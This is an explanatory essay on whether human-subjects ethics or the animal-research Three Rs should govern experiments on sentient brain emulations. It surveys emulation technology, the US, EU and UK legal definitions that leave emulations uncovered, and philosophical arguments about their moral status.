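# Human-subjects ethics or the animal-research Three Rs: which rules should govern experiments on brain emulations?

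## What are the two systems of research ethics, and what is an emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's workings when run. Nobody has made one of a human brain. One motive for the field, listed in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), is to test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and more cheaply than in living bodies. If an emulation were sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, such trials could hurt it, and researchers would need rules for running them. Two developed systems already exist. One protects human research participants and centres on consent. The other governs research on laboratory animals through the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement, the "Three Rs".

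The same study can fail under the first system and pass under the second. Suppose a company has a new epilepsy drug and suspects that high doses poison neurons. It also has a detailed scan of the brain of a woman who died last year. Its researchers start an emulation from the scan, change the model's equations to mimic the drug's effect on her neurons, and raise the simulated dose hour by hour until the emulated woman convulses. They then save the data and delete the running emulation.

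A committee that applied the rules for human participants would ask whether the emulated woman had agreed to the experiment, what the researchers had told her about the risks, and how she could make them stop. If she had not agreed, the committee would reject the study, no matter how many epilepsy patients it might help. The committee might reject it even if she had agreed, because the protocol requires the researchers to continue until she is seriously harmed.

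A committee applying the animal rules would not ask whether the emulation had agreed to the experiment. It would ask whether material that cannot suffer could yield the same data, and whether the team planned more runs than the statistics require. It would ask the team to dull the pain where possible and to stop at the first tremor if that provided enough information. Then it would weigh the remaining suffering against the value of the knowledge. A careful protocol could meet all these requirements, and the committee would say little about deleting the emulation, since laboratories routinely kill animals at the end of a study.

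### From a brain to a running emulation

The usual account of emulation comes from the technical roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). An emulation would be a software model, built from a scan of a particular brain's structure, that behaves in essentially the same way as that brain. The human or animal whose brain was scanned is called the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation does so by reproducing the internal chain of causes as well, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, a brain is a system whose state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, and whose behaviour O depends on its state through a function g:

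x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and then gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Applied strictly, this definition is too demanding for brains. They are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own background noise, so that the model does only what the original might have done.

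Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it would contain whatever the brain contained.

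Scanning is the first stage, and present methods destroy the brain. The original will therefore normally be dead before anyone runs an emulation of it, although the roadmap also has an appendix on non-destructive scanning. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, slice it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a human emulation would need a scan resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Researchers would ideally also record the brain's activity while the original is alive, because the recordings constrain the model and can later be used to check it.

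The next step is modelling. A scan yields a wiring diagram but not the strength of the signal at each contact or how the contact changes with learning, so modellers have to supply these. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how a group at Berkeley did this for a fruit fly in 2024. The group used the map to determine which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. It described every neuron by one simple equation, in which the cell accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. It gave all the neurons the same thresholds and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

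A model's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the workings of its original. Fidelity matters to the epilepsy study because many epilepsy drugs act on ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross a nerve cell's membrane. A model without ion channels has nothing for such a drug to act on. The roadmap's scale has eleven levels of detail and includes ion channels from the fifth level up. Most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to need a level between the fourth (networks of firing neurons) and the sixth (which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells).

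To run the emulation, a computer calculates one brain state after another, usually alongside a simulated body and surroundings that send it sensory signals and carry out its movements. It may run faster or slower than the original brain. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal; the models that reproduce some behaviour or circuit activity are of worms and flies.

Because an emulation starts from stored data, it can be copied exactly, unlike any earlier research subject. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists quick and easy exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, given the hardware to run it on. A copy is a running instance that starts from the same stored state as another instance. In the epilepsy study, the company could start two copies of the woman at the same moment and give the drug to only one. Both would remember the same childhood and the same last day in hospital.

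The two copies would soon diverge. Once their experiences differ, each has its own history, called a branch. The drugged copy has lived through an hour of rising nausea that neither the other copy nor the original had. Copies can diverge even if they are treated the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that noise or chaos can make emulations diverge from each other and from the original, and they cite work in which a system of only three neurons became chaotic. Two copies would remain identical only if they received exactly the same inputs and the software contained no element of chance.

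An emulation is also unusually vulnerable to whoever controls the computer. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system can erase or alter the data that make up an emulated mind, or illicitly copy the mind without leaving a trace it could detect.

### The rules for human participants

The rules for research on people grew out of a series of abuses. During the Second World War, German physicians experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. The trials that followed produced the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent. Encyclopedia.com's entry *The Belmont Report* recounts how the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in 399 poor African American men in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors lied to the men about the study and their illness, and withheld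 penicillin even after other physicians had shown in the 1940s that it worked. At the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, researchers carried out hepatitis experiments on children with intellectual disabilities between 1955 and 1972, without the informed consent of parents or guardians.

After newspapers exposed these studies, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission to work out the principles that should govern research on people. The commission set them out in 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. The report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to general knowledge, whereas medical practice aims only at the good of the patient. It then states three principles and derives a requirement from each.

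The first principle, respect for persons, has two parts. Researchers must treat people as autonomous, meaning able to deliberate about their own goals and act on their conclusions, and must protect those whose autonomy is diminished. In practice, this requires informed consent, which means that subjects receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. They should be told the study's purpose, procedures, risks and expected benefits, and that they may ask questions and withdraw at any time. The commission doubted that the standards of ordinary medicine were high enough for research, because a research subject is a volunteer and may want to know more than a patient who needs treatment. Researchers may withhold some features of a study if disclosing them would ruin it, but only if any undisclosed risks are minimal and there is a plan to inform subjects afterwards, where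 appropriate.

An agreement is voluntary if it is free of coercion and undue influence. The commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm, while undue influence includes offers such as an excessive reward. Prisoners were the commission's hardest example, because barring them from volunteering would deny them a choice other adults have, but life in prison may push them into studies they would refuse outside.

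Some people, such as infants and patients in a coma, cannot give informed consent. The commission wanted researchers to let even these subjects choose as far as they are able, and to honour their objections unless the study offers a therapy they cannot get elsewhere. A third party who understands the subject's situation must also give permission, and should be allowed to watch the research and withdraw the subject from it.

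The second principle, beneficence, obliges researchers to do no harm, and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. These duties conflict, because researchers cannot find out what is harmful without exposing someone to risk. The principle requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits, including the likelihood and severity of harm. The Belmont Report sometimes allows benefits to society to justify a risk to the subject, provided the subject's rights are secure, but the subject's own risks and benefits normally carry special weight. It never permits brutal or inhumane treatment, whatever the benefits. Researchers must limit risks to those that the study's aim requires, and should consider whether they need human subjects at all. If a study could seriously impair someone, the review committee should be extraordinarily insistent on a justification. The Nuremberg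 Code forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable the subject, with a possible exception where the experimenting physicians are also subjects.

Justice, the third principle, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. In the nineteenth century, poor patients in hospital wards served as subjects, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. The Tuskegee study was also unjust, because the researchers chose rural black men as subjects even though syphilis was not confined to them. Justice therefore requires investigators to select subjects fairly. They should not choose people because they are available or easy to manipulate. When a study is risky and offers no treatment, they should first recruit people who already carry fewer burdens. For the same reason, they should recruit adults before children.

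Outside the United States, the leading statement of human-subjects ethics is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted in 1964. According to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, its purpose was to protect all people from unethical medical experiments, and it sets out high-level principles. A working group from 19 countries prepared the latest revision, dated 2024, with two rounds of public comment.

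The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki replaces the term research "subjects" with "participants", and the WMA now urges everyone involved in medical research, not only physicians, to follow it. The WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* highlights scientific rigour and a considered distribution of benefits, risks and burdens, among other themes. The declaration's core principles predate this revision. The search for knowledge may never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant. Consent must be free and informed, a legal representative decides for a person who cannot give it, and an independent committee has to approve the protocol before the study begins.

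In the United States that committee is the institutional review board, or IRB. It must have at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person from outside the institution. The board reads the protocol and the consent form. It checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the selection of subjects is fair. It can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and it can halt a study already under way.

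Review boards approve some trials that make healthy people ill. In an early trial of a new drug, volunteers who expect no medical benefit take a small dose, and the investigators raise it in steps while watching for side effects. Boards accept this because the volunteers know what they are taking and can leave, and because the investigators have set in advance the point at which dosing stops. The epilepsy study in its original form has none of these features.

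### The rules for laboratory animals

The animal system began with a study of humane technique. The Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, a British body that wanted to reduce suffering in laboratories without campaigning against animal experiments, commissioned it in 1954 from the zoologist William Russell and the biologist Rex Burch. Their book, *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, appeared in 1959. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* (Louis-Maerten, Rodriguez Perez and colleagues, 2024) traces what the two men meant by their terms.

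The book's basic concept is "inhumanity", which Russell and Burch used as a measure of the animal's distress, not as a moral criticism of the experimenter. They divided it into two kinds. Contingent inhumanity is distress unnecessary to the experiment, such as the effects of poor housing or a stressful journey, and ordinary good care can remove it. Direct inhumanity is distress that the procedure causes even when performed perfectly. The Three Rs were a programme for reducing direct inhumanity without loss to science.

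Replacement, in the words of the 1959 definition, is "the substitution for conscious living higher animals of insentient material". A toxicology laboratory replaces live rats when it tests a compound on nerve cells grown in a dish instead. Russell and Burch also recognised a weaker form, relative replacement, in which the laboratory still uses an animal but the animal undergoes no direct inhumanity, such as a rat that is under anaesthetic from the first incision until its death. Article 4 of Directive 2010/63/EU, which governs animal research in the European Union, is stricter and calls for a method that uses no live animals wherever possible. One later definition that Louis-Maerten and colleagues quote lists computer models and tissue cultures among things that cannot be harmed, but a sentient emulation would be a computer model that can be harmed.

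Reduction means obtaining the same amount and precision of information from fewer animals. It is largely a matter of statistics. For a comparison between two equal groups, a common rule of thumb puts the number of animals per group at

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference that the team hopes to detect, divided by the natural spread among the animals. (This gives the study about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance.) If d is 1, the team needs about 16 mice in each group. If it can cut the spread by a third, say by using inbred mice in uniform housing, d rises to 1.5 and seven or eight per group will do. Going down to four would be a false economy, because the study would then more likely than not miss the effect, and all eight mice would have suffered for nothing. As Louis-Maerten and colleagues stress, reduction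 aims at just enough animals for a reliable answer, and that can mean adding some.

Refinement means making inhumane procedures less frequent or less severe for the animals that researchers still use. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a short essay, Bostrom (2018) suggests that something like the Three Rs might guide research on some digital creatures, and mentions painkillers, anaesthetics and housing that suits the species as refinements. Another common refinement is the humane endpoint, a sign of suffering that researchers choose in advance. When an animal shows that sign, they treat it, withdraw it from the study or kill it. In a poisoning study, the sign might be losing a fifth of its body weight, so that no animal has to be left to die of the poison.

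Russell and Burch measured inhumanity by the pain, fear, conflict and frustrated need an animal goes through. By this measure, a death that involves none of these adds no inhumanity. Animal-research rules therefore regulate in detail how laboratories kill animals, but allow killing as a normal end to many studies.

The Three Rs are principles for doing a study with less suffering. They don't settle whether the study is worth doing, and critics complain that they give little ethical guidance. To decide whether a study is worth doing, regulators have added a harm-benefit test, which requires that the expected benefits justify the harm to the animals. A reviewer estimates how severe the suffering will be, how long it will last and how many animals will undergo it, and weighs this against the importance of the result and the chance of getting it. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development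 of Animal Research Ethics*, reports this requirement specifically for Europe. In Britain, according to Bostrom, every project on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) needs a licence, and every application must include a cost-benefit assessment. Researchers also need personal licences, and each establishment needs its own licence and has a body for animal welfare and ethical review.

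Human research ethics also weighs risks against benefits, but only within limits set by consent and the subject's rights. Whether an animal experiment is acceptable depends mostly on this weighing. Arnason describes the contrast with a phrase from the philosopher Robert Nozick, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Utilitarianism here means adding up the harms and benefits, and Kantianism means never treating a person merely as a means to somebody else's good.

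The American counterpart of the review board is the institutional animal care and use committee, or IACUC, which must review all federally funded animal research. Its members include a veterinarian and someone with no other connection to the institution. The committee examines each protocol before work starts and asks the investigator to show that she has looked for alternatives to painful procedures. It also inspects the animal housing and laboratories at least every six months. Review boards for human research don't need to do this, since most human participants go home. The committee can also suspend a study. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each project.

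The table sets the two systems side by side on the points where an experiment on an emulation would force a choice between them.

| | Human-subjects rules | Animal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The subject must agree freely and with adequate information. A third party gives permission for someone who cannot, and the subject's own objection normally still counts. | Nobody seeks the animal's agreement. Approval comes from a committee or a public authority. |
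| Withdrawal | The subject may leave at any time. A representative may withdraw a subject who cannot decide. | The animal has no right to leave. Staff treat it, withdraw it or kill it at the humane endpoint. |
| Harm for others' benefit | Permissible within limits: the subject's rights come first, and no benefit justifies brutal or inhumane treatment. | Permissible if the expected benefit justifies the harm and no less harmful method would serve. |
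| Killing | Researchers may not plan a study that they expect to kill the subject. | Common at the end of a study. The rules chiefly govern the method. |
| Number of subjects | As many as the question needs. Each one must consent, and the selection must be fair. | The fewest that will still give a reliable answer. |
| Who speaks for the subject | The subject, or a representative who acts in that person's interest. The review board gives independent protection. | The animal-care committee and its veterinarian. No individual animal has a representative of its own. |

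## Do existing rules cover experiments on emulations?

Neither human-subjects law nor animal-research law currently covers emulations. Each applies only to the subjects named in its legal definitions, which legislators wrote with living bodies in mind. Some of the rules do cover the data researchers would use to build an emulation, but they protect the subject the data came from.

### "A living individual"

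In the United States, most federally funded research on people falls under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share (45 CFR part 46 in the HHS version). It defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the individual, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or specimens that identify the individual.

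Suppose a university ran the epilepsy study with a federal grant. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule for research funded by HHS, runs a training course on these definitions. *Lesson 2* of the course lists two examples of an intervention: assigning someone a drug, and changing the background noise to see how stress levels vary. Interaction includes electronic communication. The researchers do such things to the emulated woman all day, so the main obstacle to applying the rule is the word "living".

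The regulation doesn't define "living." A lawyer might argue that a conscious emulation with memories and plans is alive in every sense that matters to research ethics. But OHRP uses the word to distinguish living people from dead ones, and treats research that involves only information or specimens from deceased people as outside the rule. The woman died last year, so the most natural reading is that her scan is information from a deceased person.

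If the original is still alive, the second half of the definition applies. The scan is identifiable private information about a living person, and so is much of what the researchers learn by running it. The university would need a review board's approval, unless the study qualified for an exemption. The human subject would be the original, not the emulation. OHRP stresses that the subject is the person the information is about, who may not be the person providing it. For example, if an investigator asks mothers questions only about their newborns, only the babies are subjects. By the same reasoning, if researchers asked the dead woman's emulation about her living sister's drinking, the sister could be a human subject, but the emulation would not be.

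The Common Rule also has limits unrelated to emulation. It covers only research that a participating agency conducts or supports, although many institutions apply it to all their studies. If a company paid for the epilepsy study with its own money, the rule would not cover the study even if the woman were alive.

### "Live" and "vertebrate"

Institutions funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), must follow NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2002). The policy defines an animal as "any live, vertebrate animal" used or intended for research, training, testing or related purposes. An emulated mouse is not alive in the biological sense and has only a simulated backbone.

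NIH applies this definition to chicks only after they hatch, although they develop backbones in the egg. It also requires an animal-care committee to approve projects that manipulate animals before killing them for their tissue. A team that recorded a mouse's brain activity and then killed the mouse for scanning would therefore need approval for the recordings, but the committee would have no say over what the team later did to the emulation.

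The policy incorporates a set of US government principles from 1985. Under the third, researchers should consider "mathematical models, computer simulation, and in vitro biological systems". An emulation therefore counts under the American animal rules as a way to avoid using a subject. A laboratory that moved its pain experiments from mice to emulated mice would appear to be following the principle.

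The Animal Welfare Act, the main federal statute on laboratory animals, is worded differently. Its definition of an animal in the U.S. Code covers "any live or dead" dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, and any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determines is in use for research, exhibition or as a pet. This includes a dead dog but presumably not a software emulation of one. The definition of a "research facility" is a second obstacle, because it covers only institutions that use or intend to use live animals. A laboratory that bought scans of beagles and used no live animals would not be a research facility, so the Act's duties would not apply to it.

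The Act also leaves out most mammals in American laboratories, because its definition of "animal" excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* that are bred for research. Paulus-Jagric (2005), in *Laboratory Animals*, traces a dispute over these animals that lasted nearly forty years and involved all three branches of government. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had excluded them by regulation, and animal advocates went to court. In 2000 the department settled one of the lawsuits by agreeing to start writing a rule that would include them. Congress then wrote the exclusion into the statute through a 2002 farm bill (USDA, *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal*).

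The farm bill shows what worried Congress. It ordered the National Research Council to report on the implications of covering rats, mice and birds, including how many institutions used them, what protection would cost and how to keep that cost down. Chomanski considers extending the Act to animal emulations and takes this history as a warning that some of them might be left out in the same way. The warning seems fair. Emulated mice would probably be cheap and numerous, and Congress excluded real mice when it was worried about the cost of protecting large numbers of them. (Mice in NIH-funded laboratories do have protection, because they are vertebrates under the Public Health Service policy. Mice in a privately funded laboratory may have none under either federal text.)

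European law covers more species but also requires a living body. Directive 2010/63/EU applies to "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods". The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 also protects living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods, and it treats an animal as living until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. A destructive scan ends the original animal's life by that test, and the emulation has no circulation.

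European legislators included cephalopods in the directive, citing scientific evidence that these animals can experience pain, suffering and distress. The same reason applies to an emulation if it can suffer, but a regulator has to enforce the directive as written.

### Emulations as identifiable data

The Declaration of Helsinki may offer a way round the word "living", because it covers medical research on people, including research on identifiable human material and data. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) argue in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, a paper mostly about how to choose the first volunteer, that the declaration therefore covers emulation research. Scanning a volunteer's brain is plainly research on a human being. The resulting emulation is data about an identifiable person, so research on the running emulation is "arguably" covered too.

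Unlike the Common Rule, the declaration does not limit the data it covers to data about living people, so it could apply to the scan of the woman who died. But the declaration is a statement of professional ethics and binds researchers only where a law, a funder or an institution adopts it. It also lets an ethics committee approve research on stored data without consent if consent would be impossible or impracticable to obtain, as it would be from a dead woman who left no instructions.

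Where the argument works, it supports protecting the donor's privacy and control over the scan. These protections matter a great deal because an emulation would expose more than any medical record. Feygin and colleagues expect the donor's deepest secrets and most precious memories to become available to the emulation and at least the research staff. They would require a consent form that covers every aspect of the process before, during and after the procedure. Since the donor's memories include other people, they also suggest extending informed consent and later support to close relations and family.

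None of this protects the emulation from pain. If the epilepsy researchers submitted two protocols with the same scan, consent form and encrypted computer, but one stopped at mild nausea and the other continued to convulsions, a committee concerned with identifiable data would have no reason to prefer the first. Under the data clause, the emulation gets no more protection than a spreadsheet of the woman's blood-pressure readings, which is also identifiable human data.

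Treating an emulation as data can even harm it. The right to withdraw normally protects people who provide data, but here it could allow the donor to have another person erased. Feygin and colleagues compare the donor with volunteers for the Human Genome Project, who could not withdraw their sequences from the public database. They ask whether the donor could retract the uploaded information once the emulation functions as a separate individual.

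The protection also weakens as the emulation acquires its own history, even though its claim to be someone in its own right grows stronger. On the first day, nearly everything in the emulation is information about the original person, but after ten years of running separately, much of it concerns experiences the original never had. The protection doesn't cover an emulated mouse at all, because the emulation contains no human data.

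Feygin and colleagues ask whether researchers may terminate an emulation that no longer wants to work on their project, and whether a contract binds the emulation if only the original person signed it. A rule about identifiable data can't settle either question, because both concern the emulation as a party with its own interests.

### Simulation outside research

Rules that apply only to research would leave a gap even if their definitions included emulations. Under both the Common Rule and the Belmont Report, work counts as research only if it is designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and much of what people might do with emulations does not have that aim.

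*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses a less demanding technology than emulation: computer models of a specific person's thinking, built from records such as therapy transcripts, phone use and sleep data. The paper does not claim that these models are conscious. In its main example, a clinic models Diego, a patient with depression and anxiety, and tries possible treatments on the model before changing his care. Because the clinic is planning treatment, its simulations may not count as research. The same is true of an employer's simulations of which workers will burn out, or a platform's simulations of how users will react to a new design.

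The gap would be more serious for emulations. Suppose a hospital emulates a living epilepsy patient and tries twelve drugs on the emulation to find the best one for her. This is medical practice as the Belmont Report defines it. Medical practice does not need research review, partly because the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit. Here, the emulation would bear the side effects of all twelve drugs for the patient's benefit.

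The revised Common Rule also excludes certain criminal investigations and national-security operations from its definition of research. The rule might therefore not cover a police force that questioned a suspect's emulation, or an intelligence agency that tested interrogation methods on one, even if the work were systematic. American rules on animals cover more kinds of activity. The Public Health Service policy covers testing and training as well as research, and the Animal Welfare Act covers testing and exhibition.

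Bonagiri and colleagues want the duty of review to depend on what a simulation does and how risky it is, whatever the institution calls it. They also point out that consent to data processing is not consent to being modelled, so they propose separate permissions for collecting data, modelling, simulation and later uses. Diego, for example, might let the clinic use his records without realising that it will simulate his reactions. These proposals would close much of the gap for Diego but would do little for a sentient emulation of him, because they too are designed to protect the person being modelled.

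### What it would take to change the definitions

Some of these definitions are easier to change than others.

| Rule | Words that exclude an emulation | Who could change them |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | "living individual" | The federal agencies that share the rule, by issuing a new regulation |
| Public Health Service policy | "live, vertebrate animal" | HHS and NIH, by amending the policy |
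| Animal Welfare Act | the listed species; "warm-blooded animal"; "live animals" in the definition of a research facility | Congress |
| Directive 2010/63/EU | "live" vertebrates and cephalopods | The European Parliament and the Council, after which member states must change their own laws |
| UK Act of 1986 | "living" vertebrate or cephalopod | Parliament; ministers can add invertebrates by order, but an emulation is not an invertebrate |

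The Common Rule has changed recently without an act of Congress. According to HHS (2024), the agencies revised it by a final rule in January 2017 and amended it twice in 2018. But they could not cover emulations simply by deleting "living" from the definition of a human subject, because that would also turn studies of cadavers and old hospital records into human-subjects research. They would have to add a new category, such as a running emulation of a human brain.

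A campaign to add octopuses and squid to the Public Health Service policy has dragged on for years, even though that policy looks even easier to change. The New England Anti-Vivisection Society petitioned HHS and NIH to change the policy's definition of "animal." The petition relied on a 1985 statute that calls for guidelines on the care of "animals" without limiting the term to vertebrates. Scientific American reported that members of both houses of Congress later made the same request.

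In September 2023, NIH proposed guidance on cephalopods but did not change its definition of "animal". The Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program objected that the guidance was voluntary and required no record-keeping. The University of California recommended amending the definition to read "any live, vertebrate or cephalopod animal". COGR, an association of research universities, argued in its *Response to OLAW RFI on Proposed Guidance on Cephalopod Care & Use* that NIH could not extend the 1985 principles to cephalopods on its own, because the White House science office had issued them. Comments closed in December 2023, and in July 2026 NIH still listed the final text as forthcoming.

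An octopus is a live animal, so its advocates need only persuade regulators to add a group to a list. Even the University of California's wording would exclude an emulated octopus. Advocates for emulations would have to persuade regulators to protect something that is not an organism, and then agree on how to define it. Protecting "any system capable of suffering" would address what matters, but a committee would have no accepted test for that capacity. Protecting "any running emulation of a vertebrate brain" would be easier to apply, since a laboratory knows whose brain it scanned. That definition would also need a minimum level of fidelity to exclude crude models that almost nobody thinks can feel anything.

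The duties attached to each definition would need rewriting too. The Public Health Service policy, for example, requires an institution to report the floor area of each animal facility, the species kept there and the average number of animals per day. Floor area and a daily average would be poor measures of emulation research, because a laboratory might run forty thousand emulated mice on a single cabinet of servers one day and none the next.

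## Does an emulation have the moral status of the brain it copies?

Legislators have good reason to rewrite those definitions only if an experiment can wrong the emulation itself. That depends on its moral status, meaning whether its interests count for its own sake, as a mouse's do. Nobody has a test that would settle this, so much of the debate is about what researchers should assume in the meantime.

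Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed what he called a principle of analogy in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014). According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he wants researchers to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it as they would treat the original.

Sandberg argues only that emulations could have minds. An emulation is a model with essentially the same internal chain of causes as the brain, so if a mind depends only on those causes, the emulation has one too. This assumption rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of the material. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's admission that nobody can settle such assumptions beforehand, and that attempts at emulation are partly a way of testing them. Sandberg also argues for caution because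 we cannot know whether a virtual animal suffers, according to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of his talks.

Under this principle, an emulated mouse should be treated like a laboratory mouse. Researchers may experiment on either, but if they would need a good reason to pinch a live mouse's tail, they need an equally good reason to pinch the simulated one. The result is much stricter for an emulated person. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. He also holds that if doctors may not end life support for a biological person in a given condition, researchers may not shut down an emulation in the same condition. The epilepsy study would therefore be as wrong as giving the same doses to the woman herself.

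The principle is harder to apply to a poor copy. An emulation made from a flawed scan may have no healthy counterpart and may be most like an animal with a brain injury. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines could resemble severely impaired infants, and that they would feel their deficits and have no representative on any ethics committee. A team that treated such an emulation exactly like its healthy original might overlook pain that the original never had.

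### The no-relevant-difference argument

Sandberg's principle is a rule for acting under doubt, whereas *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) offers an argument about moral status itself. The argument concerns artificial intelligences with human-like capacities for reasoning, joy and suffering, and has two premises.

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them that explains why.
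2. There could be artificial intelligences that do not differ from human beings in any such respect.

It follows that there could be artificial intelligences that deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that two beings can be alike in every way that matters and still count differently, which makes ethics arbitrary. The same premise supports the view that skin colour and place of birth have no bearing on a person's moral status. An opponent therefore has to deny the second premise, and Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss four objections, all of them to that premise.

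Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant to moral status. A being's body and the material of its brain matter only through their effects on what it thinks and feels and on its relations with others. The emulated woman in the epilepsy study has the original's memories, fears and powers of reasoning. If she also feels pain, the remaining difference is that her brain runs on chips. On their view, that difference does not lower her moral status any more than an artificial leg would.

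Schwitzgebel and Garza's second argument is based on gradual replacement. Surgeons replace a small damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology in exactly the same way, and she keeps her rights. The surgeons repeat the operation until nothing biological remains. She loses no rights at any step, so a wholly artificial being can have the rights of a natural one. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that this assumes the artificial parts preserve consciousness, which sceptics about emulation doubt.

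Their main conclusion is deliberately limited to the claim that some possible artificial beings would deserve such consideration, whatever technology is used to make them. This helps them answer the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a computer could understand anything merely by manipulating symbols according to a program. They reply that Searle did not rule out every machine, and that future engineers might use artificially grown brains or other methods. That reply doesn't cover a software emulation, because it is a program running on a computer. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument for artificially grown brains and still reject it for emulations.

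To reach emulations, the second premise has to become more specific: a sufficiently faithful software emulation does not differ from its original in any relevant respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza invite this kind of strengthening, and they mention a version with "mammals" in place of "human beings", which would cover the emulated mouse. They also argue that people who create such beings would probably owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. Equal moral status would then be only the start of a laboratory's obligations. (They leave open how far being easy to duplicate changes what others owe a being.)

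### Copying the wiring without the feeling

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts the stronger premise. He asks whether a copy of the brain's wiring diagram, its connectome, would reproduce the mind, including conscious experience, and concludes that this depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

He considers three theories of consciousness. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about that state. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both define consciousness by what mental states do, so a computer that reproduced the right relations would be conscious. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, holds that consciousness arises from, and requires, the way neurons pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical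 forms. If so, the emulated woman would feel nothing, however accurate the model, because the computer would only calculate the results of that exchange without carrying it out.

Block's main evidence includes an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve letters. When a cue indicated one row after the letters had vanished, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever row it was. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could report only a few. If so, a state can be conscious without being available for report, contrary to the global workspace theory.

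Other philosophers interpret the results differently. Even if Block is right about them, refuting this functional theory would not show that only neurons can produce experience, since a better functional theory might allow for experiences that people can't report. Block also points out that nobody can explain how a pattern of brain activity could be the experience of seeing red. Mandelbaum does not see how this helps Block's case, because the biological theory cannot explain it either.

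Mandelbaum has better evidence that wiring alone is not enough. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons work, and a connectome leaves them out. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, such chemicals act on every neuron and every synapse. They can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can send people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections. Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists have to look below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it, for the functions that matter, which would make emulation much harder.

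This evidence supports demanding greater fidelity, and Sandberg and Bostrom never limited emulation to wiring. Drug trials need the chemical detail anyway, so the emulations most useful to psychiatry would be among the least vulnerable to this objection. The objection applies fully to the 2024 fruit fly model, which gave every neuron the same threshold.

Mandelbaum adds that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires and might do nothing at all. If he is right, an unfeeling copy of the woman would sit idle, and a copy that begged the epilepsy team to stop would be giving evidence of feeling. But his idea is too speculative to serve as a test, because the software calculates the emulation's speech and movements from its equations and might produce the same pleas whether or not anyone felt anything.

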